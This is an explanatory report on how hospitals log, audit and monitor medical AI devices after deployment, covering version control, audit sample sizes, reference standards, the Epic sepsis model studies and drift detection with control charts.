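Version 2 passed the comparison on both sensitivity and specificity. Passing required the whole 95% interval for the difference between the versions to lie above −10 points. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a difference of 3.6 points with an interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Specificity rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7.

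With the update, there were three more correct diagnoses among 83 people with the disease and three fewer false alarms among 217 without it. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but it doesn't establish an improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the differences were not statistically significant.

A 10-point margin is also generous for a device that finds 41% of cases, because a version that found only 35% could pass in a large enough test. Small losses at least can't add up unnoticed if the maker compares each future update with version 1 rather than with the version before it. Old test data are another weakness. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* notes that the scans date from 2005 to 2018 and that the results may not hold for newer equipment.

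The fourth step is only a partial rollback because the fallback responds to missing data, not to an update that goes wrong in use. The paper describes no procedure for withdrawing version 2. A hospital would want one, with a named person who can order the withdrawal and a working copy of the old version.

Each patient's record has to show which model ran, because Fibresolve 2 falls back to version 1 when a patient has no lung capacity measurement. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients in the test. Two patients scanned on the same morning could therefore get results from different models, while the hospital's inventory lists one product, "Fibresolve 2".

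Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. About a quarter of the public documents for those plans contained no information on how users would learn of a change, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In the rest, the most common method was a change to the labelling or instructions, which a radiologist is unlikely to reread during a shift.

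A device without a plan can still change, because manufacturers can make minor changes without a submission. A hospital therefore needs its own log of versions whether or not a device has a plan.

### When the model belongs to another company

A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when the model changes. The maker may not decide this if, for example, its device drafts X-ray reports using a general-purpose language model rented from another company. In *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) warn of models that vendors update silently. IMDRF's draft framework lists worse performance after a change in a third-party model as a risk. IMDRF advises makers to check the model's version history, how often the supplier updates it and how long the supplier will support it.

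A change control plan doesn't solve this by itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that an authorised plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model, but the maker can keep to the plan only if it knows when the model has been replaced. The maker should therefore ask for a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, which Wu and colleagues name as the model in their tests. If the record lists only "GPT" or "latest", a reviewer a year later could hardly tell which version was used.

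Even a fixed version of a language model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. Noori and colleagues measured this at a hospital system in San Diego, where a language model reads patients' notes to answer questions for reports on the quality of sepsis care. The model answers each question several times, and the majority answer is used. On average, pairs of answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was 98.9% on whether the patient had refused treatment, which the notes usually state outright, but 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. The model gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of patients when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital.

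How a reviewer can reconstruct a decision depends on the type of model. If the X-ray software in the invented case is an ordinary classifier with fixed settings, a reviewer can check the log by loading version 4.2 and feeding it the stored image, and should expect to see 0.52 again. If a language model drafted the report, a second run may produce different wording or a different finding, and the mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had falsified the record. The vendor may also have retired the model by then.

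For a generative device, then, the log has to preserve the output itself, word for word, along with any edits the radiologist made before signing. To show how the draft came about, it also needs:

- the dated version of the underlying model, and of the maker's own software around it;
- the full instructions sent to the model, including those the user never sees;
- any documents or earlier results that the software retrieved and added;
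- the settings that control randomness;
- every answer, if the software asked more than once, and the rule for choosing between them.

The problem grows when the software plans its own steps, for instance by deciding which earlier scans to fetch. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Component Testing* that such systems can take different paths from the same starting point, so testers have to define how much variation is acceptable instead of demanding identical results. A log of each step would show which path the software took for this patient.

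### What a complete log can't prove

Suppose the hospital had tested version 4.2 the week before, kept the maker's threshold and answered every complaint, but the device still gave the shadow a score of 0.20. The log would show that the decision was governed, even though it was wrong. A device with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten, and the records could be faultless for every miss. Other radiologists would have to look at the image to judge whether the reading was clinically reasonable, preferably without knowing what happened to the patient.

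The log may not explain the score either. Some devices produce a heat map of the regions that supposedly influenced the result, and a language model will generate reasons when asked. Both can look convincing without reflecting how the software produced the output. If the reviewer asks a language model today why it wrote "no suspicious findings" eighteen months ago, it generates new text that fits the question, with no memory of the earlier calculation. Even reasoning that the software saved at the time may be incomplete.

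A reviewer who has the stored image and a working copy of the old version can run a better test. If someone claims that the device mistook the shadow for a rib, the reviewer can digitally remove the rib, rerun the device and see whether the score changes.

Sometimes even a complete record of one decision cannot show why a model gave its score, because the reason appears only across many patients. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Among patients whose circulation was about to fail, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when their last laboratory measurement was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A nurse would have taken a falling score as good news, but the model had apparently learned to treat a recent blood test as a sign that doctors were worried.

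### Privacy, storage and lawsuits

A detailed log creates another way for patients' data to leak, and it records how staff behave. MedLog can reduce the exposure by storing references to clinical data instead of copies and by limiting access. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that the length of an encrypted record can still give information away, since a long one may indicate a scan or lengthy notes, and proposes making all the evidence records the same size.

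If the image archive deletes X-rays after a year, the reference in the woman's record will no longer lead to an image. The hash would still show whether a copy found elsewhere matched the original, but it can't recreate the image. A hospital that wants to be able to reconstruct decisions has to keep images and old software versions long enough to account for slow diseases such as cancer.

Storage is a weaker objection, at least for basic records. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. A much larger pilot in New York, of a model that predicts missed appointments, produced about 2.9 million. At 10 kilobytes per record, the New York log would fill 29 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Full traces from generative systems need more space. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping these for every case during pilots and after major updates,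 and for a sample of cases at other times. If a hospital also kept only a sample of its basic records, it would probably have none for the woman's X-ray.

Staff time may cost more than data storage. Wu and colleagues warn that every rule and threshold in a system like ClinGuard needs an owner and regular review. They also note that the EU's AI Act calls for automatic logging in high-risk systems, so some of the expense may be unavoidable.

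Clinicians may worry most that the AI log will be used against them in a lawsuit. Noori and colleagues say that a hospital can keep the log separate from the legal medical record, but a court may still ask for it. Here the log helps the radiologist because it shows that the screen had no box on it and that somebody else had raised the threshold, though it would hurt a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag without looking. Clinicians might also start accepting doubtful flags to avoid a recorded disagreement, and the log would then harm patients. A hospital can reduce that risk by making it quick to record a reason for an override, and by telling staff in advance who may see their individual records and why.

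## How is a device in use audited, and what can an audit find?

An audit is a planned check against stated criteria by someone who is free to report failure. Audits are needed to find a device's errors because a hospital's records of the device can be faultless even when it is often wrong. Auditors may inspect the maker's quality system, how the hospital runs the device, or its outputs. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

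### What the auditor inspects

Auditors of the maker's quality system review procedures and paperwork to check whether the company tests updates before releasing them, investigates complaints and reports serious incidents. British hospitals can do a limited version of this themselves. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists lists questions for suppliers that can be answered without looking at a scan, including requests for the supplier's surveillance plan and log of known hazards.

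An audit of how a hospital runs a device checks whether the right images reach the right version and whether staff use it as intended. It can find faults outside the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks at the Mayo Clinic, which uses 17 imaging algorithms that its own staff developed. Together these run more than 10,000 times a week, but the weekly count for two of them dropped to zero, although neither had become less accurate. In one case, the label on a type of MRI series had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the hospital's technical systems had cut off the supply of images.

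An audit of outputs compares the device's results with the patients' actual conditions. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a tool that counts and measures lung nodules on CT scans. After a software update, an internal audit compared the old and new versions' results on the same scans. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

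A maker could test, document and release an update like this exactly as its procedures require, and an inspector of its quality system would have no reason to object. But if the new version were less accurate than the old one in a particular hospital, the product would fail an audit of its outputs there. Comparing the two versions shows only that they differ. To find out which is more accurate, someone has to establish how many nodules the patients had.

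### Planning an audit of outputs

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for auditing a device in use, adapted from a framework for auditing AI in general. The auditor starts by writing down the device's intended use and the effect it is supposed to have on care. The paper's worked example is a device that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The hospital intended patients with a positive result to be admitted under the orthopaedic team, and hoped they would reach surgery sooner. A hospital that used the same device only to reorder the radiologists' worklist would worry about different errors.

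The auditor then maps what could go wrong with the device, its inputs and the people using it. Engineers do this by scoring each possible failure on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how easily someone would catch it before it did harm, then combining the scores into a "risk priority number". The hip fracture auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, where 4 meant possible injury or death for severity and several times a day for frequency. They left out the third score because staff could not easily catch most of the failures. Liu and colleagues warn that the number only ranks risks, and that there is no cut-off below which a device is safe.

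For the collapsed-lung device in the earlier example, the list might include very small collapses, X-rays of patients lying flat, patients who already have a chest drain, and images that never reach the software. The auditor needs enough of each in the sample to learn something about them.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose auditors re-read *n* X-rays that the device left unflagged and find no missed collapsed lung. If the true share of misses among such X-rays is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

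(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean cases therefore rule out only miss rates above about 3%. The auditors need about 3,000 clean cases to show that the device misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If they find one miss, they need about 4,700 cases in total.

Estimating sensitivity takes a different calculation, because only patients who have the condition count towards it. For a margin of error *d*:

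number of true cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *d*²

To estimate a sensitivity near 90% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, auditors need about 140 true cases (3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025). If 1% of patients have the condition, they would have to review about 14,000 unselected patients to find that many. At hospital A, where 10% of the patients have a collapsed lung, they would need to review about 1,400.

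Many hospital audits are far smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two rounds of checks on software that radiologists used every day to look for blood clots in the lungs. Sensitivity rose from 84.6% in the first round to 90.9% in the second, and the paper suggests that the algorithm may have adapted to feedback. But the software had analysed only 46 scans in the first round and 40 in the second. Even if half of the 46 showed a clot, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 15 points either way, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

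Both figures also exclude scans that the software failed to process (13 of 59 in the first round and 6 of 46 in the second). If clots were as common in those scans as in the rest, the software flagged about 66% of all patients with a clot in the first round and 79% in the second. A doctor who relies on the software to catch clots needs these lower figures. The fall in unprocessed scans may be a more useful finding than the change in sensitivity, because a hospital can often fix a compatibility problem.

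### Why it isn't enough to check the flagged cases

The simplest audit that the Royal College of Radiologists describes for a collapsed-lung device is to check whether the device was right about every X-ray it flagged in a certain period. This takes little work and gives the positive predictive value, but it can't reveal a miss. Over 10,000 X-rays at hospital B, the device would flag 1,160, 180 of them correctly, and miss 20 collapsed lungs among the other 8,840. An auditor who read only the flagged X-rays would get the same result if the device had missed 200 collapsed lungs instead of 20.

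In the college's more thorough audit, software searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs, and an expert reviews every case where the report and the device disagree. This finds collapsed lungs that the device missed but the radiologist noticed. If both missed one, the audit counts the case as a correct negative.

Such shared misses can be common. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined 85,220 screening mammograms that an AI would have ruled out as normal. Of these, 223 were from women with breast cancer. Radiologists had recalled 141 of these women for more tests and missed the other 82. An audit that treated the radiologists' decisions as correct would have overlooked more than a third of the cancers the AI missed.

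Adding independent readers helps an audit find missed diagnoses. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI products each assessed 3,902 emergency head scans for bleeding. All five called 3,517 of the scans negative, and nobody reviewed those further. Experts reviewed the other 385 and confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. A bleed that all five missed would not appear in the results.

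The affordable remedy is stratified sampling, in which auditors re-read a random sample from the flagged group and another from the unflagged group, then scale each result up to the size of its group. At hospital B it might go like this:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays in the period | 1,160 | 8,840 |
| Re-read by auditors | 400 | 1,000 |
| Collapsed lungs found | 62 | 2 |
| Estimate for the whole group | 1,160 × 62/400 ≈ 180 | 8,840 × 2/1,000 ≈ 18 |

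The estimated sensitivity is 180 ÷ (180 + 18), or 91%. An auditor who forgot to scale up would calculate 62 ÷ 64 and report 97%.

The sample of unflagged X-rays contained only 2 misses, so the true number among all the unflagged X-rays could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64, which puts the sensitivity between 74% and 99%. Auditors should therefore spend any extra reading time on unflagged X-rays. They can get more from that time by dividing these X-rays into subgroups and re-reading more of those that scored just below the threshold or came from a new scanner, provided they scale up the misses found in each subgroup separately.

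### Deciding what was true

The people who establish the reference standard should not see the device's output, because a reader who sees that the device has drawn a box around a shadow is more likely to agree that something is there. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the experts did see the AI's results, which, according to the paper, may have exaggerated the agreement between the experts and the AI.

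*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful evaluation at Geneva University Hospitals, which ran a commercial Aidoc product on 2,153 emergency head scans over three months. The results went to a separate archive that the radiologists could not open, and an analyst outside the study held them until six months after data collection. The reference standard was the senior radiologist's final report, which identified 331 bleeds. The software found 84.0% of them (95% interval 79.7% to 87.5%), while the trainee radiologists on call found 96.4%. Specificity was 94.4% for the software and 99.6% for the trainees.

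This comparison probably makes the trainees look more accurate than they were, because the senior radiologists were checking the trainees' reports when they wrote their own. If both overlooked a bleed, the trainee's miss was counted as a correct negative. The software's 84% is less affected, because nobody writing a report knew what the software had found.

Errors in reports can also make a device look worse than it is. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* presents 11 illustrative cases in which the software marked a rib fracture that the report didn't mention. CT scans confirmed a fracture in 7 of them. Because the cases were selected as illustrations, 7 in 11 is not an error rate for the reports, but an expert should still review disagreements before they are counted against the device.

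The definition of disease sometimes changes. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software missed or underrated 29 nodule findings, which gave it a sensitivity of 86%. Under newer European criteria from 2025, all 29 counted as negative. Auditors should set the criteria before they see any results, and keep the images in case someone needs to apply different criteria later.

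### From errors to a decision

After listing the errors, auditors look for what they have in common. In Geneva the software missed 53 bleeds, 27 of which were subdural (between the brain and its tough outer covering). Most of the subdural bleeds were layers only 2 to 5 millimetres thick. A radiologist who knows this can look harder at those places when the software finds nothing.

Subgroup results need caution because each subgroup may contain few cases. The software found only 2 of 8 chronic subdural bleeds, or 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 59%. Sarah Katharina Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz reported that three commercial lung-nodule tools, tested on 152 patients, missed between 70% and 100% of cases in some small subgroups, according to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect about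 one false alarm. Liu and colleagues recommend treating a bad subgroup result as a reason to collect a larger sample from that group.

The decision also depends on what the device adds to the work of existing staff. The Royal College of Radiologists proposes an "enhanced detection rate": the number of cases that the original report missed and the device caught, divided by all confirmed cases. In Geneva, the software flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that trainees missed, out of 331 confirmed bleeds, so its rate was 1.8%. It also raised 101 false flags, about 17 for each extra bleed. The senior radiologists caught those six bleeds anyway, so the software could at best have led to an earlier diagnosis. That might justify 17 false flags in the middle of the night, when a trainee is working alone, but not at midday.

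After an audit, according to Liu and colleagues, a hospital can keep the device with more human oversight, restrict its use or withdraw it, while the maker can retrain the model, move the threshold or change the intended use. It helps to agree beforehand on which findings will trigger action. In the college's example, disagreement between radiologists and the device rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause. The auditors should set a date for the next audit, and statistical monitoring can help detect changes in the meantime.

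### The sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals switched on

The best-known outside evaluation of a medical AI tool examined a model that the FDA had not cleared as a device. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general decision-support software, according to MedCity News (2026). In 2022 the agency clarified that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a device, MedTech Dive reported, and the FDA has since authorised sepsis products from other companies.

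In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the Epic model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5.

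Epic had published better figures, but it had defined sepsis by billing codes. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers called this definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, without saying that Epic's analysis was wrong. Hospitals enter billing codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. An alert that arrives after the doctor has started treatment can still match the code.

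Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research that suggests another problem: the model's predictions partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions. The first version used antibiotic orders among its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use across 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They kept the old version running in the background for comparison and set both to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

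| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but most of its flags were still false. Three details of the design affect how large the improvement appears.

Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are included as missed cases, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there instead of 60%.

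The headline figures also treat a whole hospital stay as one case, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for version 2 both by hospital stay and by individual prediction. The AUC was 0.86 by stay but 0.62 by prediction, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to about 4%. The figures by stay suit a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but the figures by prediction are closer to what a nurse responding to each alert would experience.

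A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common after the new version went live than before, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small effect.

Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the 2021 evaluation, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version and 95 used version 2.

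### Running a device silently

A hospital can avoid the problem of self-fulfilling alerts by running the device in "shadow mode" before anyone relies on it. The software processes current patients' data, but clinicians don't see the results, as in the Geneva study. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests auditing a device in shadow mode and then again in live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a team in Britain's National Health Service that carried out the shadow-mode audit and used the findings to configure the software and prepare the hospital's formal safety case.

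A silent period also lets a hospital choose its own threshold. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score at which Epic's new model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that running a device silently can test its accuracy, speed and technical reliability, but can't directly show whether it saves time, since nobody is using it. For the same reason, a silent run can't show whether clinicians would believe the device's output. It is also harder to arrange for a replacement than for a new product. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

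Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because the software may detect a bleed that everyone else has missed while its output is locked in an archive. In Geneva, the final reports included every real bleed the software had flagged, but the researchers learned this only afterwards. A hospital can reduce the risk by having someone outside the treating team check the disagreements within a day or so. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is no formal guidance on running silent trials, so a hospital has to write this rule itself.

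### Auditing text instead of flags

An auditor can mark a device's flag as right or wrong, but a device that drafts X-ray reports is harder to audit. One draft may contain nine correct statements and a tenth that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The model may also write a different draft if it is run again on the same X-ray. Auditors therefore need to run it repeatedly to measure how much the drafts vary, and clinicians need to grade how much the errors matter.

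Suppose auditors choose 200 X-rays and have the software draft a report on each one five times, giving 1,000 drafts. Two radiologists, who don't know which drafts describe the same X-ray, compare each draft with an agreed list of findings. They record anything left out, invented or misplaced, and grade each error by what could happen to the patient if nobody corrected it. A third radiologist settles disagreements. The auditors also report how often the first two agreed, because the grades aren't reliable if two experts apply the scale differently.

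Suppose the radiologists find serious errors in 20 drafts. If these are all five drafts for each of four X-rays, the model probably can't read a certain kind of image, and running it again won't help. If they come from 20 different X-rays, the errors are closer to random, and comparing several drafts for the same X-ray might catch them. The overall rate is 2% in both cases, so the auditors should also report how many X-rays had at least one serious error.

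A thousand drafts are not worth a thousand patients, because drafts of the same X-ray tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors in repeated drafts are unrelated and 1 if an X-ray always goes wrong or always goes right:

effective number of drafts = total drafts ÷ [1 + (drafts per X-ray − 1) × ρ]

The 1,000 drafts carry about as much information as 333 independent drafts if ρ is 0.5, and as much as 200 if ρ is 1. If all five drafts for an X-ray are free of errors, that rules out only error rates above about 45% for that image.

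Grading takes radiologists a lot of time, and another language model could do some of it. *RadCoT* tested a method in which a model checks radiology reports for errors step by step. The model missed about a quarter of the complex errors of interpretation, and the paper recommends using it as a first pass before human review. If clinicians then grade only the reports the model flags, they won't see the errors in the reports it passed, so they should also grade a random sample of those.

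### Who audits the auditor?

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares potential auditors of an AI system by how much of it they can inspect. A company's own team can usually inspect the model and its training data, but also tends to have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside researchers can usually only feed in inputs and look at the outputs, which is called a black-box audit. Regulators and hired auditors have access somewhere in between.

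Liu and colleagues argue that a black-box audit offers most of the benefit of full access, as long as the maker lets auditors run the device on new cases. The Michigan researchers used the model's scores and the patients' records, which the hospital had, to find that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. They did not need Epic's code. Makers often lack those records, so an auditor inside the hospital may have better evidence than the company does. Hugh Harvey of the consultancy Hardian Health told a radiology congress that manufacturers depend on hospitals for feedback and outcome data, DI Europe reported.

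Hospitals have reasons to prefer favourable audit results, since they chose the product and paid for it. At the Mayo Clinic, the team that monitors the algorithms also develops and deploys them. That team found and published faults in its own work, but patients elsewhere can't count on their hospital to do the same. A hospital can guard against this cheaply by having a second group re-read a random part of the auditors' sample without seeing their answers. The second group can also add some X-rays of patients with CT-confirmed collapsed lungs, without telling the auditors, to see whether they find the collapse.

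Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is itself an AI model. The same protections work in that case, because people can measure the error rate of a model that grades reports.

Many hospitals do not audit their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Hospitals that do carry out audits have no general duty to publish them, and a department that finds nothing wrong may see little reason to write a paper. Published audits are therefore a poor guide to how devices perform on average. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to share their audit methods and findings, and keeps a register that shows which hospitals use the same product.

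Makers' own figures can be even harder to obtain. When Wong and colleagues compared their results with Epic's internal tests of the new sepsis model, they cited a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company. Epic's AUCs, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were close to what the researchers found. But a hospital that had not been in the meeting could not have checked how Epic defined sepsis, which patients it left out, or whether it counted hospital stays or single alerts.

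## How can a decline in performance be detected after deployment?

An audit in January can't detect a fault that begins in February, so a hospital has to keep measuring the device between audits.

### Why unchanged software can get worse

A locked model always gives the same output for the same input, but it can become less accurate as patients, equipment or treatments change. Dolin and colleagues sort these changes, called drift, into three kinds.

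In covariate shift, the inputs change but their link with disease stays the same. For example, the local population ages, and a model trained mostly on data from people in their fifties is now used on people in their eighties. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the link between inputs and disease changes. For example, if a new variant of a virus causes milder illness, the same symptoms carry a lower risk of death than they did in the training data.

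If a laboratory adopts a new test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, this changes both patients' test results and the risk that a given result implies.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google mammogram-reading system in London. They set its threshold using scans from 2016, then ran it silently at 12 sites in 2023. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women for more tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The threshold no longer suited the images, although the system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and new scans.

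One possible clue in the older scans is that the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a similar problem with another product, where setting a separate threshold for each type of scanner cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

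Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had found the problem by counting recalls, without waiting to learn which women had cancer.

### A worked control chart

Suppose staff at hospital A check 100 of the collapsed-lung device's flags every week. Half of the flags there are false, so an average week has 50 false flags. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Then something changes, and the average rises to 55.

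The simplest tool is a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single week's count reaches a limit:

limit = usual average + *L* × standard deviation

With the customary *L* of 3, the limit is 65. A rise to 55 will rarely produce such a week, so the chart can miss it for months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 50 − 2.5)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's count of false flags. The 2.5 is an allowance for chance, set at half the rise that the hospital wants to detect. The sum can't go below zero, so a good year doesn't build up credit that would hide a bad month. Suppose the hospital investigates when the sum passes 20, and the first seven weeks after the change go like this:

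| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | 56 | 53 | 58 | 51 | 57 | 59 | 54 |
| Cumulative sum | 3.5 | 4 | 9.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 19 | 20.5 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week reached even 60. A lower limit would have caught the change sooner, but it would also have caused more false alarms in the years when nothing was wrong:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a rise to 55 |
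|---|---|---|
| One week with 60 or more | 35 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |
| One week with 65 or more | 11 years | 36 weeks |
| Cumulative sum over 15 | About 2 years | 6 weeks |
| Cumulative sum over 20 | About 6½ years | 8 weeks |
| Cumulative sum over 25 | About 18 years | 10 weeks |

(The figures for the cumulative sum are approximations, and assume that it stands at zero when the change begins.)

The cumulative sum is clearly better for detecting a small, lasting rise, but if false flags jumped to 65 a week, both kinds of chart would usually signal the change within two or three weeks. A third type, the exponentially weighted moving average, suits gradual change. It averages all the weeks so far but gives recent ones more weight.

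The right alarm limit depends on how much harm a delay in detection would cause. At hospital A, each week of delay means about five extra false flags per hundred. The chart could instead track missed collapsed lungs if staff re-read unflagged X-rays. A hospital would then probably accept more false alarms to detect a decline two weeks sooner. *KAISEN* (2026) tested alarm limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations on clinical risk models with simulated drift. In one group of patients, the highest limit produced no false alarms but would have left a degraded model in use for longer. *KAISEN* recommends no default limit, on the grounds that this choice cannot be made by statistics.

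### Comparing new data with old

Checking flags takes time, so many monitoring systems look only at the inputs and ask whether this month's patients resemble last year's. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a measurement such as age, it finds the point at which the two groups differ most in the share of patients at or below that value. If 30% of last year's patients were 50 or younger and 37% of this year's are, the gap at that age is 7 percentage points. The test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level when the largest gap exceeds:

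1.36 × √[(*n*₀ + *n*₁) ÷ (*n*₀ × *n*₁)]

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, the limit is 6.1 points. With 100,000 in each, it is 0.6 points, so a large hospital network will get alarms for differences that no clinician would care about.

Comparing whole images or records requires a different measure of distance between two sets of data. Dolin and colleagues describe how to turn any such measure into a statistical test. The analyst calculates the distance between the old and new data, then pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the distance again. The analyst repeats the random split 1,000 times and counts how many splits give a distance at least as large as the original one. If fewer than 50 do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the old and new data.

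Small samples also make monitoring less reliable. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles for general machine-learning systems. One popular measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 cases. The paper warns that engineers who get too many alarms start to ignore them or switch them off.

Even a real shift in the inputs may be harmless, for example if a hospital sees more 80-year-olds and the device is as accurate for them as for everyone else. A decline in performance that input monitoring misses is more dangerous. In a simulation reported in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), monitors on all 22 inputs gave no reliable signal while the model's precision (positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

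Outputs are as easy to monitor as inputs, and Kelly and colleagues found their threshold problem by monitoring outputs. But outputs can also change when a device is working correctly. A device that detects pneumonia should flag more patients in a winter when pneumonia is more common.

### Looking every week

The usual 5% significance level gives a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single test. If a hospital tests an unchanged device every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

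One way to limit false alarms from repeated checks is to fix their total risk for the whole monitoring period and divide it among the checks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, set the limits of a cumulative sum chart this way. They tested it on past records from San Francisco, using a locked model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They allowed a 20% risk of a false alarm and started the chart in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart showed that the change appeared to have begun in May. Possible causes included changes in how anti-nausea drugs were given and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic. Because the chart does not identify the cause, Feng and colleagues recommend that a hospital have a team ready to investigate.

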